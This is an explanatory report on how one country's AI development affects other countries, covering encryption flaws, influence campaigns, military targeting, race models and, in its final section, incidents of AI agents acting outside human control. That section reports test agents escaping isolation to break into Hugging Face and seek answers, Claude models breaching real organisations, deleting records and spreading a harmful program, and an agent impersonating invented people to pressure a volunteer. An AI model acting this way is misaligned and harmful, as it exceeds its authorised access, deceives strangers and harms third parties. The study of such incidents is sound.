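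The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one of the four papers describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment* (2026) that the attack does not break the main American lattice standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new encryption. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

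Other discoveries, still unpublished, concern encryption already in use. Because of them, American officials urged a faster switch that same week, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies issued a joint warning. The next day Bitcoin, whose security depends on encryption, fell to its lowest price in two years, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

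A bank in Nairobi may now have to replace its encryption years earlier than it planned. The cost comes from a direct effect, and the bank can't sensibly avoid it. It would be odd for the bank to complain about the discovery, because the weakness existed before anyone knew about it, and publishing it gives the bank time to act. The bank would have a much stronger complaint against a government that found a practical attack and kept it secret to read the bank's messages.

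Secrecy is sometimes justified for a while, as it was until Tencent protected WeChat's users. But changing the world's encryption takes years, and new encryption can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already copied, so it is best to find weaknesses before anyone depends on the system. In September, China published 119 proposals for new standards and invited researchers everywhere to test them. AsiaOne reported that a Finnish and Chinese team credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical.

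Discoveries of this kind can affect other countries as early as the research stage, even if the developer never sells or releases the model. Export controls would achieve little, because foreign mathematicians may reach the same result.

### Influence campaigns

Some attackers try to influence people's opinions. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

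Nobody knows how many minds the campaigns changed. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials denied them, which shows that people noticed the claims but not that they believed them. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive under the right conditions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion among the 3,160 participants had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared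 with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

So AI persuades best when people deliberately listen to its argument, which a foreign intelligence service can't easily arrange. The experiment covered only one policy, and hidden persuasion might work better on questions people know little about. Still, this evidence falls well short of supporting the common fear that covert AI will sway a whole electorate.

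A campaign can also be wrong even if it is ineffective. Governments have always argued their case to foreigners, and a Russian embassy may publish any number of AI-written essays under its own name, because readers can then discount them. Forged documents and invented journalists take that choice away, so the readers have not given the undeceived consent that Mill required. The Latin American researchers had even more reason to object, because the operators tricked them into doing the work.

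If OpenAI is right about who was responsible, Russia and Iran committed these acts deliberately. The United States was involved because one of its companies, OpenAI, supplied the tool when it offered ChatGPT to the public. OpenAI could limit that involvement by closing the accounts, but this would not stop an operator who wrote the same articles with an open model.

### Biological and military use

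An engineered disease could spread to every country, including the attacker's own, so the external share of the harm could be close to one. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, so nobody can say with confidence how much a model adds to the danger. But the possible harm is so large that even a small increase in its probability is a real risk to people abroad. Much of the same knowledge helps researchers make vaccines, which is a reason for developers to limit dangerous assistance to people they can vet rather than withhold it from everyone. Outsiders become a risk when they gain access to a capable model through sale, theft or open release.

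Armies use AI abroad openly and on purpose. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In its first 24 hours, the Maven system, made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. This pace leaves less time to question each target, even though many people can check targets at the same time.

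One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

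Whatever the inquiry finds, the decision to let AI help choose targets in Iran directly affected Iranians, who had not consented to it, so it was not a self-regarding choice. Some wars are justified, and better targeting might spare civilians. A government can defend its use of AI on either ground, and outsiders can judge that defense by the laws of war. But it can't claim that its army's use of AI abroad is nobody else's business. That claim is much more reasonable when an army uses the same software at home to order boots or schedule repairs.

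Military effects begin at internal use, when the army uses the system against people abroad, so they don't require a sale or export. In one sense they are easy to contain, since the government only has to refrain from using the system that way.

### What safeguards can hold back

A government has less control over what strangers do with its country's models. But while the weights stay private, it can require developers to monitor customers, refuse dangerous requests and limit the strongest abilities to people they have checked. OpenAI's rules classify a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. When early tests could not rule this out for a forthcoming Astra model, OpenAI tested its safeguards more heavily and strengthened its security.

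Resellers weaken these measures, but they have to keep opening new accounts, which costs money and gives the developer more chances to catch them. Safeguards can therefore work fairly well without stopping everyone. Unlike a complete ban, they also let a hospital use the model to test its own defences.

These measures don't stop a gang that runs an open model on its own machines. Even if the United States withdrew every American chatbot, the gang could continue with Artex and a Chinese model. China can't recall the model either. The engineer who wrote Artex could delete the original page, but the FBI found copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still circulating.

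A country in that position can still reduce the harm by arresting attackers on its own territory, warning foreign victims when it learns of an attack, and helping software companies fix flaws before they become widely known. Current attacks are also fairly easy to detect because the programs generate a lot of conspicuous network traffic, although the NCSC warns that later versions may be harder to detect.

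## How one country's progress puts pressure on others

A country could keep Heron, the imagined model, inside one building, never attack anyone with it, and still make people abroad less safe. Suppose Heron is halfway through training. Officials in a rival country have read about Heron's enormous data centre and noticed which researchers its developer has hired. Then they hear that early versions of Heron write better software than any of their country's models.

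The officials can't tell what Heron is for. A model that writes good software could modernise a tax office or break into an air-defence network, and the developer may not have decided yet how to use it. If the officials assume Heron is for civilian use and are wrong, their country may have no time to catch up. So they press their own laboratory to finish its next model in spring instead of autumn. To save time, the laboratory cuts safety testing from six months to two.

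Race pressure is the push that one country's AI progress gives others to move faster or take less care. If a rival rushes out a model in response to Heron, an accident with that model could harm the rival's own people, the people of Heron's home country, and others who had nothing to do with either project. Most AI projects, such as Canada's tax chatbot, put no such pressure on anyone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why haste is dangerous. A developer is safe as long as its AI models stay within the range of ability it knows how to handle. When they are about to leave that range, the developer has to hold back until safety research catches up, and a race makes that harder. A race also gives researchers less time with AI models at each level of ability. The race may attract more money for safety research, so halving the time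 need not halve the progress, but some problems only show up after months of use.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes it as a situation where much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbors. Britain, however, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain intended it to.

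The security dilemma can arise without hostile intent. A rival responds to what a country could do, partly because the next government may have different intentions. The dilemma can also arise before a country releases any AI product, just as a warship can frighten people without leaving harbour. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a review of Jervis's argument, Charles Glaser explains that states seeking only security can still push each other into competition.

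One country's progress doesn't always push others to respond. Jervis compares some cases to two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Both would rather have the stag, so they will cooperate if they trust each other, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects the other is about to. In other cases, trust isn't enough because each side would rather cheat even if the other cooperates. A state that could survive being cheated can also wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was more relaxed than Austria about upheavals on the Continent, because Britain was an island and Austria had strong neighbours on every side.

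Officials can also talk themselves into a race. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and it concluded that Britain should build.

### A small race, worked out

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

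A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, its score is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. The laggard can beat that with a safety level just under 0.6, for a payoff of almost 0.6. It would get only 0.5 by letting the leader win, so it takes fewer precautions.

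The leader therefore has to take some risk too. At a safety level of 0.8 it scores 0.8, and the laggard could win only by cutting its own safety level below 0.4, for a payoff of less than 0.4. Losing to the leader now gives the laggard a payoff of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it no longer gains by racing. The result is a 20% chance of disaster, even though both teams wanted to avoid one and the stronger team won.

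The leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 1 instead of 0.5, the same gap of 0.4 would give a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. If the gap also shrank to 0.1, the chance would rise to 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk before anyone knows how capable the teams will be. With μ = 2 and e = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

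| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

In the first row, every team chooses a level of care s = μ ÷ (e × number of teams), which is 1 with two teams and two-thirds with three. Taking slightly less care raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both cases, but a team with a one-in-three chance of winning has less to lose from making its own victory less safe than a team with an even chance.

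The other rows show that knowing more can be dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team winning. Public knowledge can instead lower the risk when enmity is low and skill matters less. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

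*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Few of these programmes are near the front of the field, though, so the number that matters is probably closer to two or three.

### When a small lead is not decisive

The percentages depend on some strong assumptions, including that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and reached a different conclusion about information.

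In this model, two states race to develop AI, and luck affects who wins. A state's chance of winning depends on the size of its lead and on m, a number that sets how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and more than 99% if m is 30. When m is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so it takes more care.

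In this model, making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they learn their capabilities are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. In the main illustration, which assumes high enmity, the added danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The model was also applied to races where the loser can cause an accident too, which is more like AI, since both sides train and run powerful models. Both states then take less care, because neither can secure a good outcome by its own caution.

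The researchers illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. If the United States had seen proof of a huge Soviet lead, it might have given up the race. It saw no proof, believed it was behind, and built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. The researchers chose these cases to fit the theory, so the cases don't test it.

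Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why a marginally better AI system should bring military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. This is a good argument for a low m, but governments act on what they believe. The best Chinese systems are only months behind the best American ones. If leaders on both sides think a small lead is decisive, they are in the dangerous part of the model even if they are wrong.

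In another model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, both firms race forever. When it is moderate, two outcomes are stable. Either both firms race, or the leader stops at a certain distance beyond the safe level and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

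Whether the firms pace themselves or race depends on what each expects of the other, much like the choice facing Jervis's hunters. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

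### What governments and companies did

Politicians often cite a rival country to justify a decision they would have made anyway. To show that a rival's progress caused a decision, one would want evidence that the decision came after that progress, that nobody had planned it before, and that the government's other motives can't explain it.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Two other American AI developments that month were planned before R1 came out, so they are poor evidence of DeepSeek's influence. Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety on the day of R1's release, as his party had promised the previous July. The next day, after many months of preparation, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up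 to $500 billion on data centres.

The American restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 is a better candidate. It came after DeepSeek released R1, and some officials and members of Congress cited DeepSeek in arguing for it. But officials had already been considering the restriction under Biden, and the Trump administration reversed it that summer, then allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December. A government driven mainly by fear of Chinese AI would be unlikely to allow those sales, although the administration argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

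The Chinese record is similar. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting that China had to recognise its gaps in AI and called for self-reliance, especially in chips and basic software. He clearly had American progress in mind, but also American export controls, which gave China a reason to want its own chips however good American models were. That August, the government published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy. It had announced the idea in March 2024, so neither R1's success nor the American measures of 2025 can have been its origin.

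Evidence about companies is more direct. After R1's success, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI had already promised its next reasoning model within weeks, so the effect on that release may have been small. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its safety rules that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

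On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that measures against the risks could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump answered the next day that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

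Trump cited China, but he also said that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he and his allies consider the safety concerns overblown or self-serving. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have little reason to slow down even if China had no AI. Competition with China probably makes his position easier to defend, but his answer doesn't show that it is the reason he holds it.

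China rejected the slowdown too. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Yet *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security had published an essay that same weekend on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Officials who worry about AI may still refuse to slow down, as the race models predict, but a government that wants economic growth would also refuse.

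Beijing also objected more specifically to Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, which he made alongside his call for a global slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Whatever the merits of the two proposals, a rival that hears them together will suspect that the slowdown is a way to keep it behind.

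There is fairly good evidence that companies feel pressure to race each other. The evidence also shows that governments watch each other, often mention each other, and respond to deliberate restrictions. It is much harder to find a decision that one government made only because of another's progress.

### Who gains from talk of a race

Some people who talk about a race want things that the race would justify. In March 2025, OpenAI told the American government that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted works. That may be true, but OpenAI would have wanted the right to use those works for free even without Chinese competition.

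In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that AI companies are racing each other for market share and investors' money. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in that race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could benefit a company in the lead, and a national emergency could benefit one that wants fewer rules.

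People who stand to gain from a race may still be right that it is real, but their interest is a reason to check their claims. The American belief in a Soviet missile lead came partly from the Air Force, which estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959 and which would receive much of the money for American missiles. Even a false belief like this one has real effects, because the rival sees only the missiles built because of it.

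If companies would hurry anyway, foreign progress adds less pressure than they say, and Heron's home country is responsible at most for the extra haste. For example, if a laboratory would have cut its testing from six months to three to beat a local competitor, but cuts it to two because of Heron, then Heron accounts for one month of the four-month cut.

### Whether a rival's haste is the rival's own doing

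Heron's home country could say that even this month isn't its concern, because it trained a model, and officials abroad chose to rush in response to the news and could have decided otherwise. Lawyers often treat a free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of responsibility, so someone who sells a ladder isn't answerable for a burglary committed with it. Companies have also shown that a developer can resist the pressure. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment where it was training, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

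The other reason to exclude a rival's response is that including it could destroy self-government altogether. If a rival's alarm always counts against a country, the most easily alarmed government gets to decide what everyone else may do. Jervis quotes a historian's summary of how Metternich, the Austrian statesman, justified supervising the small Italian states. He argued that every state was sovereign in its internal affairs and must not interfere in another's. But a wrong step at home might disturb a neighbour's peace, and that disturbance was itself interference, so Austria had a duty, in the name of independence, to supervise its neighbours.

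The opposing view has some support in an English case, *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). In 1770, Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. It landed by a stall, and a bystander threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It landed by another stall, whose owner did the same, and it exploded in the face of a man named Scott, who lost an eye. Shepherd argued that he hadn't thrown it at Scott. The court held him responsible because he had started it and the others had acted to protect themselves.

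A government that believes a rival may soon be able to disable its defences is in a similar position to the stallholders. It can be expected to take risks in response, as most governments would. If the leading country profits from its lead and knows that the lead will frighten others into taking risks, it seems too convenient for it to describe those risks as somebody else's decision.

Unlike throwing a firework into a crowd, training a model usually isn't wrong in itself. A rival government also has months to respond, rather than the second or two the stallholders had, and could ask for talks, strengthen its defences or build its own model carefully. So a rival's response should count as an effect of the first country's choice only if that country could foresee it, if it is reasonable given what the rival can know, and if the first country passed up a practical way to make it less likely.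 Metternich's alarm at a constitution in Naples would fail the second condition. A rival's rush to match a model that could break into its military networks could meet all three if the developer's government had refused to discuss the model.

A country that skips safety tests because another country is ahead is still responsible for that choice. The leading country is responsible too, but that doesn't reduce the other's blame, just as two people can each be fully to blame for one accident.

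A rival country has a fairly weak complaint about its own haste, because it chose to hurry and had no right to stay level. A country outside the race, such as Uruguay, has a much stronger complaint. If either side's rushed model causes a disaster that spreads, Uruguayans suffer from a contest they did not enter and could not leave. They can object to both countries, and neither can excuse itself by blaming the other.

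### Proposals to limit the pace

By late 2026, the companies were proposing ways to ease this pressure. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared measurements, common rules for reporting incidents, and compatible national standards, with the United States in the lead. That same week, Altman argued for global standards at the UN Security Council and said no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

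In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The principles would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, and include wider measures to pace the leading models.

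On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI is itself one of the competing laboratories, and Constantin reports that the two men argued shared rules were necessary to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind.

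OpenAI suggested measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower is better, and OpenAI published its own scores.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. He explains that perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns from text. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. A company could stay within the limit by holding its perplexity steady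 while its models kept getting better at the work people worry about.

Two competitors exchanging figures they used to keep secret is progress, and further measures could cover the later stage of training. A larger gap is that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Another is that both companies are American. An agreement between them could reduce the pressure they put on each other, but it would do little about the pressure between the United States and China unless Chinese laboratories joined.

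### Whether anything can hold the pressure in

A country acting alone could try secrecy. This worked for South Africa, whose nuclear programme was small and whose rivals didn't know how far it had got. Frontier AI needs huge data centres and thousands of staff, so rivals will know that something is happening but not what. The United States had the same kind of incomplete knowledge when it overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that secrecy also makes public debate about the risks harder.

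A country could try openness instead. Showing a rival the truth may calm it if the gap is wide and relations are tolerable, but may alarm it if the two are close. Openness about methods also helps the rival catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to reassure rivals without helping them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

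METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing. An inspector trusted by two governments could similarly see the details and report only whether each side was keeping its commitments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests reporting how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A competitor would not learn how to build a model from any of these figures.

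The leader may also have to offer the follower something. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the agency that inspects nuclear sites, analyses a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an enforcer, because each side loses by leaving. But when the prize for being first is high, it holds only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes. AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material, because uranium is much easier to count than experiments on a computer.

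An agreement between countries therefore has the best chance of reducing race pressure, but no country can make one alone. For frontier models, this pressure crosses borders. A government can still lower it by inviting inspectors, warning rivals about accidents, and not boasting of a lead it intends to use to dominate others. If it refuses even these easy steps, its claim that other countries are responsible for their own haste becomes much weaker.

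The pressure begins at the research and training stage, when rivals learn of a project, and sometimes earlier, when they only suspect one. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt of the danger, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

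## AI systems that act outside human control

A laboratory that rushes its work may lose control of its model. The resulting harm differs from a cyberattack or an air strike because nobody orders it. The people running the model gave it a different task, and they may not find out for days that it has broken into someone else's computer.

The models involved are agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each step. An agent becomes an uncontrolled autonomous system when it acts in ways its operators did not authorise and cannot quickly stop.

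### Degrees of lost control

The mildest cases end within an hour. For example, an agent looking for a cheap train ticket might email strangers for their discount codes until its owner notices and closes the program. A case is more serious if nobody notices for weeks, and worse still if the agent has copied itself onto rented computers, because switching off the original won't stop the copies. In the extreme case, nobody can shut the system down, either because too many copies exist or because hospitals and power grids would fail without it.

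*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the worst outcomes into human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can no longer change where their society is going. Disempowerment could happen without an accident if people handed over more and more decisions until they had no practical way to take them back. None of these outcomes requires an AI system that hates anyone. A system might gather extra computing power and passwords just to finish its work, because they help with almost any task.

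National borders do little to stop an AI agent. A computer in Ohio contacts one in Singapore the same way it contacts one next door, though the reply takes about a quarter of a second longer. An agent looking for a file or a password will go wherever it finds one, and it may have no information about which country that is. China and some other countries filter internet traffic at the border, but they have to let ordinary business traffic through, and an agent's traffic can look much like it.

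Borders hinder the people trying to stop an AI agent more than they hinder the agent itself. A developer can shut down its own machines, but if a copy of the agent is running in a foreign data centre, the developer needs help from the data centre's owner or a foreign court.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its internal network over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had shut the intruder out and reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it or which model the agents ran on.

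Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then searched other companies' computers for the answers. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

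The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also used four accounts on four other online services, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models on its site. An altered model could have harmed anyone in the world who downloaded it.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and its staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI then shut down the model mainly responsible and secured its weights. It could have acted much sooner, because in late May one of its teams had seen agents getting online without permission. But the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

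It's unclear whether the agents entered a computer outside the United States. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. OpenAI mentions servers in four unnamed regions, but these could all be in the United States, since cloud companies treat places as close together as Ohio and Virginia as separate regions. If every server was American, that was luck, because the agents were looking for answers and would also have taken them from a server in France.

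The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the break-in had nothing to do with a sale. Agents first got online without permission on 26 May, while OpenAI was still training its new research models. An effect of this kind can therefore begin during research and training, before the developer has a finished model to use or sell.

### Claude's break-ins during testing

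OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The security firm Irregular had built the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left that access open.

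In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program, which 15 real computers ran during the hour or so it was online. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the access this gave it to enter the company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

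The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these break-ins dated from April. In September, a fuller assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the original search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It says it has told everyone affected, but it has not published their names or countries. A foreign government therefore can't tell from the public record whether any of its companies were affected.

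In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because Claude kept treating the real internet as part of the simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought instead that Claude had been biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue, and reckless about the harm it might do. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

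The new explanation is more worrying for people abroad because a reckless model is reckless in every laboratory that runs it, whereas a developer can correct a faulty connection in one test. Newer models appear to behave better, but they are still not safe. In a simulated version of the test, two later models took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack.

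### A British test of American models

Another incident certainly crossed a border. On 28 July 2026, Britain's AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of American models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 test runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

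In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project on GitHub, an American site, and posed as several invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm and found no evidence of real harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided.

AISI had given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do, so the agents did not escape. Responsibility is therefore divided between two countries, because American companies trained models that would deceive strangers to finish a task and a British agency chose the conditions in which they did so. AISI also had some warning, since the unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

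OpenAI and AISI regained control by stopping their tests, while Anthropic discovered its incidents only after the runs had ended. Anthropic says Claude never tried to copy itself elsewhere, and OpenAI has reported no escaped copy of its model. The incidents are therefore near the mild end of the range, although some of Claude's runs involved more than 30 hours of active work.

A mild incident could still cause a serious crisis if the victim misread it. Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing would have seen a skilled attack from American computers, and they might not have believed a later explanation that it was a testing accident. Before the American and Chinese leaders met in May, policy experts recommended a hotline for AI crises, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry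 overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*.

### How likely a severe loss of control is

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that AI systems had become better at working on their own and that people still risked losing control of them, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. The reverse happened in Anthropic's incidents, where Claude treated real companies as part of a test.

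Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 0.38%. These figures include deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, and all predate the agents of 2026.

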